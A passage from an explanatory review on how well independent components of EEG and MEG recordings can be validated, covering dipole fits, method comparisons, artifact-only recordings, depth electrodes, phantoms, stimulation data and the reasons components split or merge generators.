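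A single dipole can closely reproduce the scalp map of a large patch of cortex. Scherg, Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Taking the EEG Back Into the Brain*, simulated a curved sheet of cortex with seven dipoles, calculated its map at 40 electrodes and fitted one dipole to that map. The fit left only 0.02% of the map's variance unexplained for a patch of 5.2 cm² and 0.17% for a patch of 20 cm², about 5 cm across. Both figures are far below the typical 2 to 5% error when fitting a dipole to a real epileptic discharge, so a good fit can't show whether the active area is the crown of one gyrus or several whole gyri.

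The best-fitting dipole can also lie deeper than the cortex that generated the signal. In the simulation, the patch lay at 80% of the distance from the centre of the head to its surface, but the best dipole for the largest patch lay at 67%. If a patch wraps around a gyrus, the dipole moves to the base of the gyrus, in white matter that generates none of the signal. Scherg and colleagues explain this by imagining a flat sheet that closes the open end of the patch. A closed, uniformly active surface produces no field outside itself, so the patch must have the same external field as a flat sheet across its base.

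### How researchers fit a dipole

A dipole has six parameters, as *Review on solving the forward problem in EEG source analysis* explains. Three give its location and three give the strength of its current along each axis. To predict its map, researchers need a model of the head that describes how current spreads through brain, fluid, skull and skin. At EEG frequencies the voltages are proportional to the strength of the dipole, as *Inferring neural sources from electroencephalography* explains, so the predicted map for a dipole at location r is

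m̂ = G(r) d,

where d holds the three strengths and G(r) is a matrix, calculated from the head model, with one row per electrode. For any given location, least squares gives the best d directly. The program then only has to search for the location where the match is closest.

Researchers measure the match by the residual variance, which Koshiyama, Miyakoshi and colleagues (2020), in *Neurophysiologic Characterization of Resting State Connectivity Abnormalities in Schizophrenia Patients*, define as

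residual variance = var(m − m̂) / var(m),

where m is the component's map and the variance is taken over electrodes. Suppose a map has weights of 10, 4, −6 and −8 at four electrodes and the best dipole predicts 9, 5, −5 and −9. The errors are 1, −1, −1 and 1, so the residual variance is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/(100 + 16 + 36 + 64) = 4/216, or 1.9%. A real fit needs many more electrodes, because six parameters are enough to match almost any four values.

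Because the formula squares the errors, a threshold allows larger errors than its percentage suggests. At a residual variance of 15%, the typical error is √0.15, or 39%, of the typical weight in the map. At 5%, it is 22%. Koshiyama and colleagues used the 15% threshold and an automatic classifier to choose components for calculating connections between brain areas in 265 people, and kept an average of 12.5 components per person. They note that researchers often take the dipole-like maps of components as evidence that ICA is physiologically valid.

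### Independence and dipole-like maps

A good dipole fit carries some weight as evidence because ICA does not use the electrode positions. If someone shuffled the channels, ICA would find the same time courses and give each channel the same weight as before. Nothing in the algorithm favours maps that vary smoothly across the head.

Delorme and colleagues tested whether methods whose components are more independent also produce more dipole-like maps. They used 71-channel recordings from 13 people who memorised series of letters, with about 300,000 time points per person. They separated each recording with 22 methods: 20 forms of ICA and related techniques, PCA, and sphering, the form of whitening that most ICA algorithms start from.

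To measure independence, the team calculated how much mutual information each method removed. For the channels x, this measure of dependence is

I(x) = Σ h(xi) − h(x),

where h(xi) is the entropy (a measure of unpredictability) of one channel and h(x) is the entropy of all of them together. Nobody can estimate the joint entropy of 71 channels from a recording of this length. But ICA's transformation u = Wx changes the joint entropy by exactly log|det W|, so the unknown term cancels when the two mutual informations are subtracted:

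I(x) − I(u) = Σ h(xi) − Σ h(ui) + log|det W|.

The team used a histogram to estimate each remaining entropy, which concerns a single signal. They then fitted a dipole to every component map, using a head model of four nested spheres. They excluded two electrodes near the eyes, where the model is inaccurate. The table lists ten of the 22 methods and the share of each method's maps with a residual variance below 10%.

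| Method | Mutual information removed (kbit/s) | Near-dipolar maps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AMICA | 43.12 | 48.6 |
| Extended infomax | 43.02 | 43.8 |
| FastICA | 42.71 | 35.5 |
| SOBI | 42.51 | 24.5 |
| Sphering | 42.34 | 87.0 |
| AMUSE | 42.14 | 11.9 |
| PCA | 41.86 | 4.4 |
| SONS | 41.76 | 37.5 |
| eeA | 39.98 | 27.4 |
| ERICA | 38.78 | 39.7 |

AMICA, a relative of infomax that learns the distribution of each component instead of assuming its shape, did best among the ICA methods on both measures. It found an average of 34 near-dipolar maps among 71 components, while PCA found about three, mostly of large eye artifacts. ICA also produced far more dipole-like maps than the scalp patterns at randomly chosen moments of the raw recordings.

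The team then compared 18 of the methods at a stricter threshold of 5%. The share of near-dipolar maps rose almost linearly with the mutual information removed (r² = 0.96), which they consider compatible with the idea that many components come from single patches of synchronous cortex. *A Framework to Evaluate Independent Component Analysis applied to EEG signal* (Frank, Makeig and Delorme, 2022), a later paper from the same group, argues that the linear relation can't be predicted mathematically, so it must come from the biology of the sources.

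Biology could reasonably explain why the two measures rise together. If the recording is a mixture of nearly independent generators with dipole-like maps, a method that gets closer to the true mixture will score better on both. But the generators don't have to be in the brain. Delorme and colleagues acknowledge that eye movements, scalp muscles and faulty electrodes can also have roughly dipole-like maps. They think eye artifacts probably explain why even PCA fell on the line.

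### Sphering passes the test too

Sphering produced near-dipolar maps for 87% of its components, far more than any form of ICA. Like ICA, it does not use electrode positions. But sphering, like any whitening method, leaves the rotation undetermined, so it can't separate sources.

Sphering whitens the data and then rotates them back so that each component stays as close as possible to one of the original channels. Its maps are the columns of C^(1/2), the matrix square root of the covariance matrix C. Suppose two neighbouring electrodes have unit variance and a correlation of 0.8, and a distant third electrode is uncorrelated with both. The map of the first sphering component is then 0.89 at the first electrode, 0.45 at its neighbour and 0 at the third. A dipole just below the first electrode, pointing straight out of the head, would produce much the same pattern.

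Sphering turns the correlations that volume conduction creates into smooth, focal maps. A method can therefore produce dipole-like maps without using electrode positions or finding any generators. This weakens the argument that ICA's maps must be right because ICA does not use electrode positions.

The dipoles fitted to sphering components lie one below each electrode and almost all point outwards, which would make sense only if the cortex were smooth. About two thirds of the cortex lies in folds, according to Scherg and colleagues. A patch on the wall of a fold produces a dipole that points along the scalp. Sphering had trouble reproducing the maps of sideways eye movements and of a forehead muscle, which have dipoles of this kind. When Delorme and colleagues matched sphering components to AMICA components by their maps, the time courses also agreed poorly, so they left sphering out of the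 later comparisons.

Most forms of ICA start from sphered data, so they must lose dipole-like maps as they run. In AMICA, the share of dipole-like maps falls from about 87% to 48.6% while the components become more independent. Greater independence therefore goes with more dipole-like maps across the finished results of different methods, but not within a single run. Delorme and colleagues note this loss and attribute it to the components adapting to the actual sources, which is plausible because real sources include tangential ones and pairs of linked areas.

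Sphering removes 98% as much mutual information as AMICA, because most of the dependence between channels is plain correlation. All 18 methods in the comparison lie within 3% of one another, so the straight line covers a narrow range of independence. Small differences can still be meaningful, and Frank and colleagues found that AMICA, FastICA, PCA and a newer relative of infomax kept nearly the same order in every person.

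### Which methods are on the line

Delorme and colleagues left out sphering. They also left out SONS, eeA and ERICA, explaining that these had removed less mutual information than sphering. But they kept six other methods that had also removed less than sphering: FOBI, EVD24, EVD, icaMS, AMUSE and PCA.

The published table can be used to check how much this matters. It lists the shares of near-dipolar components at the 10% threshold, where the relation for the 18 methods is slightly weaker than at 5%.

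| Methods included | Number | r² at the 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The published selection | 18 | 0.93 |
| Only those that removed more mutual information than sphering | 12 | 0.94 |
| The published selection plus sphering | 19 | 0.26 |
| The published selection plus SONS | 19 | 0.59 |
| The published selection plus SONS, eeA and ERICA | 21 | 0.02 |

The result holds when the stated rule is applied consistently, so the relation exists among the methods that work well on these data. It disappears when all three excluded methods are included, but eeA and ERICA lie so far from the rest that they dominate the calculation. Delorme and colleagues suspect that the three methods' default settings suit a few channels of idealised data better than 71 channels of EEG, and results from a badly tuned method are weak evidence about ICA in general.

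SONS more convincingly shows that a decomposition can have many dipole-like maps but little independence. It removed 0.10 kbit/s less mutual information than PCA, yet 37.5% of its maps were near-dipolar, a higher share than FastICA's.

Delorme and colleagues also reported a probability below 10⁻¹² that the relation arose by chance. This overstates the evidence because the calculation treats the 18 methods as independent observations, but several are variants of one another. Three have JADE in their names, for example, and the team sorted the 18 into four groups. The relation was weaker within individual recordings, with an average r² of 0.64, though it was positive in 12 of the 13.

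### Which people are in the data

Delorme and colleagues chose 14 of 23 people by the quality of their ICA decompositions, so the recordings were not a random sample. They judged seven of the decompositions to be "better", with many maps that looked like the projection of a single dipole, and seven "poorer". They later excluded one of the 14 recordings because no method removed much mutual information from it.

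Choosing people by how dipole-like their maps look can inflate the share of dipole-like maps, so 48.6% may be too high for the general population. Half of the recordings were deliberately chosen to be poor, so the size of the bias is hard to guess. The selection could also favour extended infomax and similar methods, because the team judged the recordings by their extended infomax maps. It seems unlikely to have created the whole ranking of 18 methods, which includes methods very different from extended infomax.

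More recent papers have confirmed the calculation on the same 13 recordings but have not tested it on other people. Frank and colleagues added two newer algorithms and obtained an r² of 0.97. *AMICA-Python* (Huberty and O'Reilly, July 2026) reports 0.964 for the original 18 methods and 0.962 after adding its own versions of AMICA. In the same paper, three implementations of one algorithm produced 29.1%, 30.0% and 30.9% of maps below the 5% threshold, so differences of one or two percentage points between methods mean little.

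Ablin, Cardoso and Gramfort (2020), in *Spectral independent component analysis with noise modeling for M/EEG source separation*, used recordings from the same collection to test a method that separates sources by their power spectra. On its own, the method found fewer dipole-like maps than infomax. Using it to filter out noise before running infomax produced more dipole-like maps than infomax alone, and less mutual information between pairs of components. This supports the link between independence and dipolarity with a method that the 2012 comparison did not include.

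Their results also show that a laboratory can raise its percentage by extracting fewer components. When they reduced the data with PCA and extracted only ten components with infomax, about 70% of the maps had a residual variance below 10%, or about seven maps per person. In the 2012 study, infomax with all 71 components reached only 41.6%, but that is about 30 maps per person. Percentages from studies with different numbers of components are therefore not comparable.

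### One dipole for two sources

Some components need two dipoles, because a blink involves both eyes and some brain components reflect two areas that work in synchrony, one in each hemisphere. Delorme and colleagues used one dipole for every component anyway. They argued that the eyes are close enough together for the error to be small, and that brain components that clearly needed two dipoles were rare, about one per decomposition. Koshiyama and colleagues allowed for such cases by fitting pairs of symmetrical dipoles.

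But a single dipole can fit well even when two sources are active. When a person hears a sound, both auditory cortices respond, and about 100 ms later a negative wave appears at the front of the scalp. Scherg and colleagues fitted one dipole to this wave and obtained a goodness of fit of 97%, or a residual variance of 3%, which would pass even the 5% threshold. The dipole lay in the middle of the brain, between the two real sources.

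The wave was an average response, not an independent component, but a dipole is fitted to both in the same way. If ICA merged the two auditory cortices into one component because they always respond together, the component could have the same map and the same misleading dipole. We can't tell how often this happens from Delorme and colleagues' counts, because they identified two-dipole components by inspecting the maps.

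The team acknowledged most of these limits. They called their measure "rather crude" because they had no MRI scans and so used a spherical head and standard electrode positions for everyone. They cite an estimate that replacing a person's own head with the best-fitting sphere adds about 3% to the residual variance. The relation with independence was strongest at a residual variance threshold of 6%, which they suggest is not far above the smallest error their simple model allows. They also noted that a low residual variance does not rule out sources other than a single compact patch.

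### What the map shows about purity

A perfect dipole fit can also belong to an impure component, as the two-electrode example shows. Its true maps were (1.0, 0.3) for the blink and (0.2, 1.0) for alpha. Take again the case of u1 = blink + 0.3 alpha and u2 = alpha. The maps that ICA reports are the columns of W⁻¹, the inverse of the unmixing matrix. Since P = WA, they are

W⁻¹ = AP⁻¹.

In this example, the calculated maps are (1.0, 0.3) for u1 and (−0.1, 0.91) for u2. The contaminated component, u1, has exactly the blink's map, while the map of the pure alpha component, u2, is wrong. Changing the factor of 0.3 to any other number would not change the map of u1.

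In the other case, u1 = blink and u2 = alpha + 0.1 blink. The map of u1 becomes (0.98, 0.2), which is wrong even though u1 contains only the blink. The map of u2 is still exactly the alpha map, (0.2, 1.0), despite the contamination from the blink.

In general, a component has the exact map of its generator only if none of that generator's activity appears in the other components. A correct map is therefore evidence that the component captures all of its generator's activity, but not that it contains nothing else. This holds exactly only when there are as many generators as electrodes. An eye component with an excellent dipole fit can thus still contain brain activity, and the fits of Sun and colleagues could not rule this out.

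A good dipole fit is a weak test even of completeness. Suppose two generators have equally strong maps that don't overlap, and a fifth of the blink's amplitude has leaked into the other component. The blink component's map then has an error of 0.2²/(1 + 0.2²), or 3.8% of its variance, and adjusting the dipole's position can reduce this further. The component passes the 5% threshold, but if the blink measures 100 µV, deleting the component leaves 20 µV of the blink in the data.

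A dipole count is an even less direct measure of purity, since it is only the number of maps that look acceptable. In Frølich and Dowding's pedal experiment, it also did not predict which methods removed muscle activity best.

### Fitting dipoles to recordings without a brain signal

A null test can measure how often a component looks like a brain source when no brain source is present. Researchers run their whole analysis on data known to contain no brain sources and count how often they find one anyway.

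In *Independent Component Analysis of Gait-Related Movement Artifact Recorded using EEG Electrodes*, Snyder, Kline and colleagues (2015) isolated the movement artifact in EEG recorded while people walk. Each step shakes the head, electrodes and cables, and ICA is a common way to remove the resulting artifact. The team put a silicone swim cap on ten volunteers to block all electrical signals from the body, including those from the brain, eyes, muscles and heart. Over it they placed an artificial scalp, a very short wig soaked in conductive gel, with an electrical resistance within a factor of ten of real scalp. They then attached a 256-channel EEG system as usual, so the electrodes could still record movement.

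The volunteers walked on a treadmill for ten minutes at each of four speeds, from 0.4 to 1.6 metres per second. The team filtered out the slowest frequencies, removed noisy channels and kept about 126 spread-out channels per person. They ran AMICA on these channels and fitted dipoles to the resulting components. A second ICA algorithm gave almost identical results.

Of about 1,250 components, 72 had a residual variance below 15%. Of these, 63 had dipoles outside the brain. The other nine, each from a different person, had dipoles inside it. Seven of the nine had similar maps and lay mostly along the midline, in the sensorimotor and parietal areas, where researchers expect activity during walking. Of the remaining two, one was in the cerebellum and the other at the very front of the cortex.

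Snyder and colleagues emphasise that residual variance and location correctly identified 99% of the components as non-neural, which supports the dipole test. Only about 6% of the artifact components had a residual variance below 15%, while almost half of AMICA's components from real EEG in the 2012 study had one below 10%. The recordings and caps differ, so the comparison is rough, but dipole-like maps are much more common in recordings that contain real electrical generators than in recordings of movement.

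For a study of walking, however, the nine false brain components matter more, since they amount to nearly one per person. If such a study kept ten brain components per person, about one in ten could be a movement artifact, assuming ICA treats the artifact the same way when brain activity is present. These false components would also tend to be located in the same area. Researchers usually look for components that several people share, so a component near the sensorimotor midline in seven out of ten people would look like a finding about walking.

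The team also tested whether the false components were repeatable. They divided each person's data in half, with equal amounts from every walking speed, and ran AMICA on each half. In six of the ten people, both halves again contained a component inside the brain with a residual variance below 15%, within about 11 mm of its counterpart in the full data. In the other four, at least one of the analyses produced no such component.

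Repeatability therefore can't show that a component comes from the brain. People walk in much the same way from minute to minute, so the artifact is as regular as a brain rhythm and ICA finds it each time. The first EEG paper on ICA offered agreement between two runs on the same data as evidence. Comparing the two halves is a harder test because they contain different data, but artifact still passed it in more than half of the volunteers. Repeatability is still useful for rejecting components, such as the dipoles in the cerebellum and at the front of the cortex, which did not recur.

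The components from the artifact recordings were also nearly independent. At the fastest speed, ICA reduced the average mutual information between pairs of signals from 0.086 to 0.012, compared with a drop from 0.23 to 0.016 in real EEG from people walking. The false brain components among them also had maps that passed a common dipole threshold, and in six people they recurred in separate data.

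Snyder and colleagues think the false locations may come from artifacts that occur at several places on the head in time with each step. Because these artifacts are not independent, ICA may merge them into one component, and the dipole fit then puts a single source between them. In a test with a motionless artificial head, the same laboratory found that this happens with two distant sources that overlap as little as half of the time. The auditory example works the same way, but the step artifacts come from outside the brain and their average position falls inside it. Snyder and colleagues also considered slight cap movements and tension on the electrodes as possible causes.

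The team could still distinguish the false components from brain activity by their time courses. The power spectra had peaks at the step frequency and its multiples, especially at the two faster speeds, and power rose and fell over a broad range of frequencies during each stride. The team advises researchers to exclude such components. But they knew in advance that every component was an artifact, so they did not test whether someone without that knowledge could tell the difference. They also note that cortical activity can change over a broad range of frequencies, in which case the rule would reject brain components.

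The experiment can't show what ICA does when brain activity and movement artifact are both present. The artifact might then contaminate brain components instead of forming separate ones. To find out, Snyder and colleagues proposed adding recorded movement artifact at several strengths to clean EEG from seated people, then running ICA on the sum.

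## Have cortical components been checked against known brain sources?

A dipole fit estimates where a component comes from, and checking that estimate requires independent evidence of activity there. The strongest evidence comes from epilepsy patients recorded simultaneously with electrodes inside the brain and sensors outside the head. Model heads rank next because researchers know every signal in them, although none comes from a brain. Electrical stimulation through electrodes in the brain provides an exact source location in a living head, but the main studies used it to test methods other than ICA. Functional MRI provides the weakest evidence because it shows which regions' blood flow varies with a component, not which region generates it.

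### Electrodes inside the brain

Before epilepsy surgery, surgeons sometimes implant depth electrodes, thin rods with a row of contacts about 2 mm long, to find where the seizures begin. Between seizures, the contacts also pick up epileptic spikes, which are brief, strong discharges. Pizzo, Roehri and colleagues (2019), in *Deep brain activities can be detected with magnetoencephalography*, recorded MEG from 14 patients with depth electrodes in place. They marked 16 to 185 spikes per patient in the hippocampus or amygdala, two structures deep in the temporal lobe, and ran ICA on the MEG around those spikes. They looked for components that correlated with the signal from a depth contact, and checked by eye that the peaks coincided, because a delay would suggest that the activity had spread from elsewhere.

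In eight of the 14 patients, at least one component matched the hippocampus, the amygdala or a neighbouring structure. When the team instead ran ICA on the continuous recording, without using the depth electrodes to choose the data, six patients had such a component, including five of the original eight.

Locating the components was harder without using the depth electrodes. With them, the team could localise nine of 11 matching components, and in seven of the nine the estimated source included the structure that the component correlated with. Without them, the team could localise 14 of 20. Nine of these were in the inner temporal lobe, but only four were in the matching structure.

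ICA found activity that other signals had hidden, since only five of 115 components were visible in the MEG at the moment of the spike. But some components correlated with several brain areas at once, such as one patient's component that matched the hippocampus, the thalamus, the insula and the perirhinal cortex. ICA may have merged several generators, or these areas may be active together during a spike, and the correlations fit both explanations.

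Spikes from these deep structures are harder to find in EEG because the skull weakens electric fields. Ternisien, Cecchin and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting the Invisible*, studied seven patients with nine networks of spikes in the inner temporal lobe. The spikes averaged 729 µV at the depth contacts. At the scalp they averaged only 7.1 µV, according to a review by He, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Virtual iEEG from Scalp EEG*. That is weaker than the background EEG, so individual spikes were not visible there.

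Ternisien and colleagues averaged the scalp EEG around 10, 20, 30 or more depth spikes, ran ICA on the one-second average and kept the three components with the highest kurtosis. A component passed if it peaked within 19.5 ms of the depth spike, it stood out from the background at that moment, and an expert accepted its waveform and scalp map.

The component with the highest kurtosis passed in 46 to 52% of cases, depending on the algorithm, and the differences between algorithms were not significant. The second and third components passed in 7% and 3%. Chance could explain those two results but not the first, since a peak at a random moment in a one-second window falls within 19.5 ms of the centre about 4% of the time. After the team required more spikes per average, replaced components that peaked far too early or late, and dropped two networks with too few spikes, the top component passed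 in 60 to 80% of cases.

These are percentages of averages, not of people. The 195 averages came from nine networks, and each larger average included the spikes from the smaller ones. Some networks passed almost every time once the average included enough spikes, while one never passed when the team added spikes in their original order. ICA also had very little data, because one second at 512 samples per second gives 512 points per electrode, compared with about 300,000 in the study by Delorme and colleagues.

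Barborica, Mindruta and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting seizure onset from surface EEG with independent component analysis*, tested ICA on the start of seizures. They recorded 14 patients with 20 to 37 scalp electrodes and excluded six, four of whom had no seizure during the simultaneous recording. For each of the other eight, an epileptologist chose the component that best showed the seizure from those with a residual variance below 10%. The dipoles of the chosen components lay an average of 47.2 mm (SD 23.2 mm) from the centre of the area where the seizure began.

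Two of the eight patients had a focus near the surface, both in the right parietal cortex. In one, the component captured activity of about 60 Hz that was barely visible in the raw scalp recording, and its dipole lay 4.4 mm from the nearest contact in the focus. In the other, the component matched a pair of contacts in the focus better than any others, but its dipole lay 38.6 mm from them. The other six patients had deeper foci, and their components matched the contacts there much less well.

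The team measured agreement as the share of moments and frequencies at which the coherence between component and contact exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold so that random noise would exceed it 5% of the time, so unrelated signals should score about 0.05. Contacts in the focus scored only slightly higher, averaging 0.059. The evidence for a match therefore comes mostly from the two patients with superficial foci, which are also the closest counterparts to the cortical components that most EEG researchers study.

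### Why a correct component can disagree with a contact

A depth contact samples a few millimetres of tissue, while a scalp component reflects several square centimetres of cortex. He and colleagues describe a study of about 600 spikes from 16 patients, in which 90% of spikes involving more than 10 cm² of cortex were recognisable on the scalp, compared with 10% of smaller ones and none below 6 cm². A flat, round patch of 10 cm² is about 36 mm across, so a dipole at its centre would be 18 mm from a contact at its edge. A distance of that size between dipole and contact therefore does not show that the component is wrong.

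A depth-electrode contact also records a mixture of sources. He and colleagues cite ICA of depth recordings from four patients, in which the largest component explained, on average, less than half of a channel's variance. If a generator supplies half of a contact's variance and the rest is unrelated, even a scalp component that captures that generator perfectly correlates with the contact at only √0.5, or about 0.71.

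Some activity at the contact may never reach the scalp at all. He and colleagues write the two recordings as

x = Lₛq + noise and y = Lᵢq + noise,

where q is the activity of the brain, x the scalp recording, y the depth recording, and Lₛ and Lᵢ describe how the activity spreads to each set of electrodes. If a change in q satisfies Lₛδq = 0 but Lᵢδq ≠ 0, it alters the depth recording and leaves the scalp recording unchanged. ICA cannot recover such activity, however well it separates the rest.

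A fairer comparison calculates what each contact should record if the estimated source is right. *Assessing Strengths and Limitations of Magnetoencephalography Source Imaging With Intracerebral EEG* (July 2026) did this with simultaneous MEG and depth recordings, and found a median error of 15.6 mm for epileptic spikes in nine patients. It estimated sources across the whole cortex from the MEG sensors, whereas Pizzo's and Barborica's teams compared components with the contacts directly.

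Patient selection and electrode placement limit all of these studies. Surgeons implant electrodes only where they suspect the focus, so a component may come from an area that no contact covers. Barborica and colleagues acknowledge that even the discharge they recorded may have started elsewhere. The implanted rods also left no room for up to ten scalp electrodes. Epileptic spikes are easier to detect than ordinary rhythms because they are much stronger, but most of the foci in these studies were deep, which makes their spikes harder to detect. The results therefore cannot be converted directly into a success rate for ordinary cortical components.

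### Heads with artificial sources

*Human electrocortical dynamics while stepping over obstacles* tested ICA on a phantom, a model head that emits known signals. The phantom was made of dental plaster and contained six antennas, each of which emitted half-second bursts at its own frequency, from 7 to 37 Hz. A motorised platform moved it to reproduce the head motion of a volunteer walking at up to 2 metres per second. The signals ICA recovered had a correlation with the emitted signals of 0.89 using standard EEG, and 0.92 when each scalp electrode was paired with a second electrode that recorded the noise.

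As the two-electrode example showed, a component can be substantially impure even with a correlation this high. The frequencies are a stricter test because a pure component should contain only its own antenna's frequency. The standard EEG failed this test because its components did not have distinct frequencies, even though its correlation was only 0.03 lower.

*Spectral independent component analysis with noise modeling for M/EEG source separation* reports tests on a motionless MEG phantom with a dipole at one of eight locations and one of three strengths. The researchers extracted 40 components from each recording and fitted a dipole to each component. At the weakest strength, their spectral method located the source more accurately than infomax.

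For every method, however, they kept only the component whose dipole lay closest to the true one. This makes the test easy, because one of many dipoles can lie near the true one by chance. If 40 dipoles were scattered at random through a sphere with a radius of 8 cm, the nearest one to a point well inside it would be about 2 cm away on average. Researchers who study a real brain can't choose a component this way because they don't know the true location.

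Several phantoms contain both brain sources and artifacts, or add movement:

- *Induction and separation of motion artifacts in EEG data* used three sources in a phantom that moved up and down.
- Richer, Downey and colleagues (2020), in *Motion and Muscle Artifact Removal Validation Using an Electrical Head Phantom*, combined four brain and four muscle sources on a robotic platform.
- Downey and Ferris (2023), in *iCanClean Removes Motion, Muscle, Eye, and Line-Noise Artifacts from Phantom EEG*, used ten brain and ten contaminating sources, but to compare cleaning methods other than ICA.

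Researchers could calculate the matrix P for a phantom, which they cannot do for a living head. But an antenna has a fixed position and orientation, the plaster head had far fewer antennas than a typical cap has electrodes, and the bursts occurred at random. These conditions suit ICA, so a phantom can reveal failures caused by movement or noise but cannot show that patches of cortex behave like antennas.

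### Stimulation at a known place

Doctors also pass small currents through depth electrodes to map brain functions. The current spreads to the scalp and creates a signal with a precisely known origin. Mikulan, Russo and colleagues (2020), in *Simultaneous human intracerebral stimulation and HD-EEG, ground-truth for source localization methods*, published an open dataset, Localize-MI, with 61 stimulation sessions from seven patients. They sent 0.5 ms pulses of 0.1 to 5 mA through pairs of contacts in healthy tissue while 256 electrodes recorded from the scalp. They used the stimulation signal rather than natural rhythms because a rhythm's generator might not lie exactly at the contact.

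The team tested three source-imaging methods, which estimate activity across the whole cortex, using 4,800 combinations of method, settings and electrode layout per session. The error of the best combination for each session averaged 5.39 mm across sessions. Across all combinations, errors generally ranged from about 2 to 50 mm. The best results show what the methods can achieve, but researchers can't choose settings this way without knowing the true location.

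*Validating EEG source imaging using intracranial electrical stimulation* is closer to how components are usually treated because it fitted single dipoles. In 11 patients with 37 scalp electrodes, the average localization error ranged from 10.3 to 26 mm, depending on the depth of the source and the assumed conductivity of the skull. At the standard conductivity, the average error rose from 14.4 mm for sources within 10 mm of the inner skull to 23.4 mm for sources deeper than 40 mm.

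| Study | Patients | Known place | Method | Average error (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mikulan and colleagues | 7 | Stimulated contacts | Source imaging, best settings | 5.4 |
| *Validating EEG source imaging using intracranial electrical stimulation* | 11 | Stimulated contacts | Single dipole | 10.3 to 26 |
| Barborica and colleagues, preliminary data | 6 | Stimulated contacts | Single dipole | 18.9 |
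| Barborica and colleagues | 8 | Start of seizures | ICA, then single dipole | 47.2 |

Most of the seizures in the last row began deep in the brain and may have spread over a large area, so the row doesn't show that ICA made localisation worse. Barborica and colleagues also tried two source-imaging methods in place of the dipole on the same components, but their average errors were 49.7 and 55.1 mm, so this did not help. The stimulation data suggest that the sparse electrodes alone would cause an error of about 19 mm, well below 47 mm.

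*CANDLE* (2026), an October preprint, used another set of stimulation recordings to test a source-imaging method trained on simulated data. This method also estimates sources directly from the scalp EEG. Running ICA on Localize-MI would show whether a component can isolate a signal from a known place in a living head, and how much location error the decomposition adds. Even a good result would be weak evidence of how well ICA isolates ordinary rhythms, because a short, repeated pulse has the rare, sharp peaks that ICA separates most easily.

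### Coupling a component to blood flow

Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity over several seconds. It is too slow to follow an EEG wave, but researchers can test whether the size of the wave on each trial predicts the blood signal. A common model for the signal at one place in the brain is

signal(t) = β₀ Σ h(t − tₖ) + β₁ Σ (aₖ − ā) h(t − tₖ) + noise,

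where tₖ is the time of trial k, aₖ the size of the component on that trial, ā its average, and h the typical blood response to a brief event. The β₀ term captures the response that all trials share. If β₁ differs from zero, the blood signal at that place rises or falls with the component from trial to trial.

The best-known work of this kind concerns the error-related negativity, a wave that appears at the front of the head just after a person makes a mistake. According to the review *Simultaneous EEG-fMRI*, Debener and colleagues found that the wave's size on one trial was related to the person's behaviour on the next. *Electrophysiological correlates of the BOLD signal for EEG‐informed fMRI* includes their work among studies that correlated single-trial waves with blood flow. Schmüser, Sebastian and colleagues (2014), in *Data-driven analysis of simultaneous EEG/fMRI using an ICA approach*,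 applied the idea to independent components during a task in which people respond to some signals and withhold a response to others.

A correlation with blood flow doesn't identify a component's generator. The same review of EEG correlates describes an experiment by Mulert and colleagues on the N1, the wave that both auditory cortices produce about 100 ms after a sound. When people tried hard, trials with a larger N1 had a stronger blood signal in the anterior cingulate cortex, near the midline. The cingulate may have contributed to the N1, or effort may have increased both signals. Blood flow also can't show whether a component is pure, since a component that contains two generators can correlate with blood flow at both locations. Researchers also have to extract the component from EEG that contains the heartbeat artifact produced in the scanner.

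### Alpha, frontal theta and mu

Most EEG studies of cortical components concern ongoing rhythms, not epileptic spikes or stimulation pulses. Of the three best-known rhythms, only alpha has any support from electrodes inside the brain, and that support is indirect. *Subcortical electrophysiological activity is detectable with high-density EEG source imaging* compared scalp EEG with recordings from deep-brain stimulation electrodes. According to He and colleagues' summary, the study enrolled four patients and excluded one who had no clear alpha peak. In the other three, with eyes closed, the estimated sources lay 14.8 to 23.5 mm from the electrode contacts.

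This is evidence that alpha activity below the cortex can be detected on the scalp, but it does not validate the usual occipital alpha component, which researchers attribute to visual cortex. The study also used the signal from the deep electrodes to find the matching source, so it did not test whether the source could be found from the scalp recording alone.

None of the depth, phantom or stimulation experiments described here tested a component of frontal theta (a rhythm of about 4 to 8 Hz over the front of the head) or mu (a rhythm near 10 Hz over sensorimotor cortex). Researchers usually identify these components by their maps, their spectra and how they change with activity, since theta tends to strengthen with mental effort and mu weakens during movement. The work on the error-related negativity gives frontal components some related support, but that wave is a response to mistakes,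 not an ongoing rhythm.

A component whose activity changes with effort or movement is likely to contain brain activity. The change is much weaker evidence of where the source is, because activity in muscles and distant brain areas can change at the same time. The location of mu components matters particularly in walking studies, where recordings with the brain signal blocked also produced dipoles near the sensorimotor midline.

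## Why do components split one generator or merge several?

In the matrix P = WA, a generator split across components has several nonzero entries in its column, and a component that merges generators has several in its row. These errors occur when a recording breaks one of ICA's assumptions or has too little data to estimate W accurately. Real recordings do both to some degree, and each problem produces its own kind of error.

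### More generators than electrodes

In the two-electrode example, the matrix that separates the blink from alpha is

u1 = (x1 − 0.2 x2)/0.94 and u2 = (x2 − 0.3 x1)/0.94.

Suppose a third generator, perhaps a patch of cortex near the top of the head, reaches both electrodes equally, with the map (0.5, 0.5). It enters the blink component with a weight of (0.5 − 0.1)/0.94 = 0.43 and the alpha component with a weight of (0.5 − 0.15)/0.94 = 0.37. The third generator is now split between the two components, and each component mixes two generators. If the third generator's amplitude is 20 µV, it contributes 10 µV at each electrode, and removing the blink should leave that unchanged. Deleting the blink component instead leaves 1.5 µV of it at the front and 7.4 µV at the back.

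No other choice of W avoids the problem. A pure blink component needs electrode weights that cancel both the alpha map and the new map, and with two electrodes only weights of zero do that. In general, n electrodes can cancel n − 1 unwanted maps. If there are more unwanted maps than that, some of their activity remains in the component, and a weak generator may get no component of its own, as happened with the microsaccade spike in a quarter of Hipp and Siegel's volunteers.

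### Discarding dimensions before ICA

Many laboratories reduce the number of components available for the generators in the head by running PCA before ICA. They keep the largest principal components until these hold, say, 95% of the variance, then run ICA on those. This saves computing time and leaves fewer components to inspect. *Dimensionality Reduction and Channel Selection of Motor Imagery Electroencephalographic Data* pointed out that the practice assumes that the relevant brain activity lies in the largest principal components, which nobody had verified quantitatively for brain recordings.

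The assumption fails in the two-electrode example. Suppose the blink has 100 times the variance of alpha. The first principal component then holds 99.3% of the total variance, so a laboratory that keeps 99% discards the second component and, with it, 78% of alpha's variance. The remaining 22% is mixed with the blink in a single signal, which ICA cannot separate.

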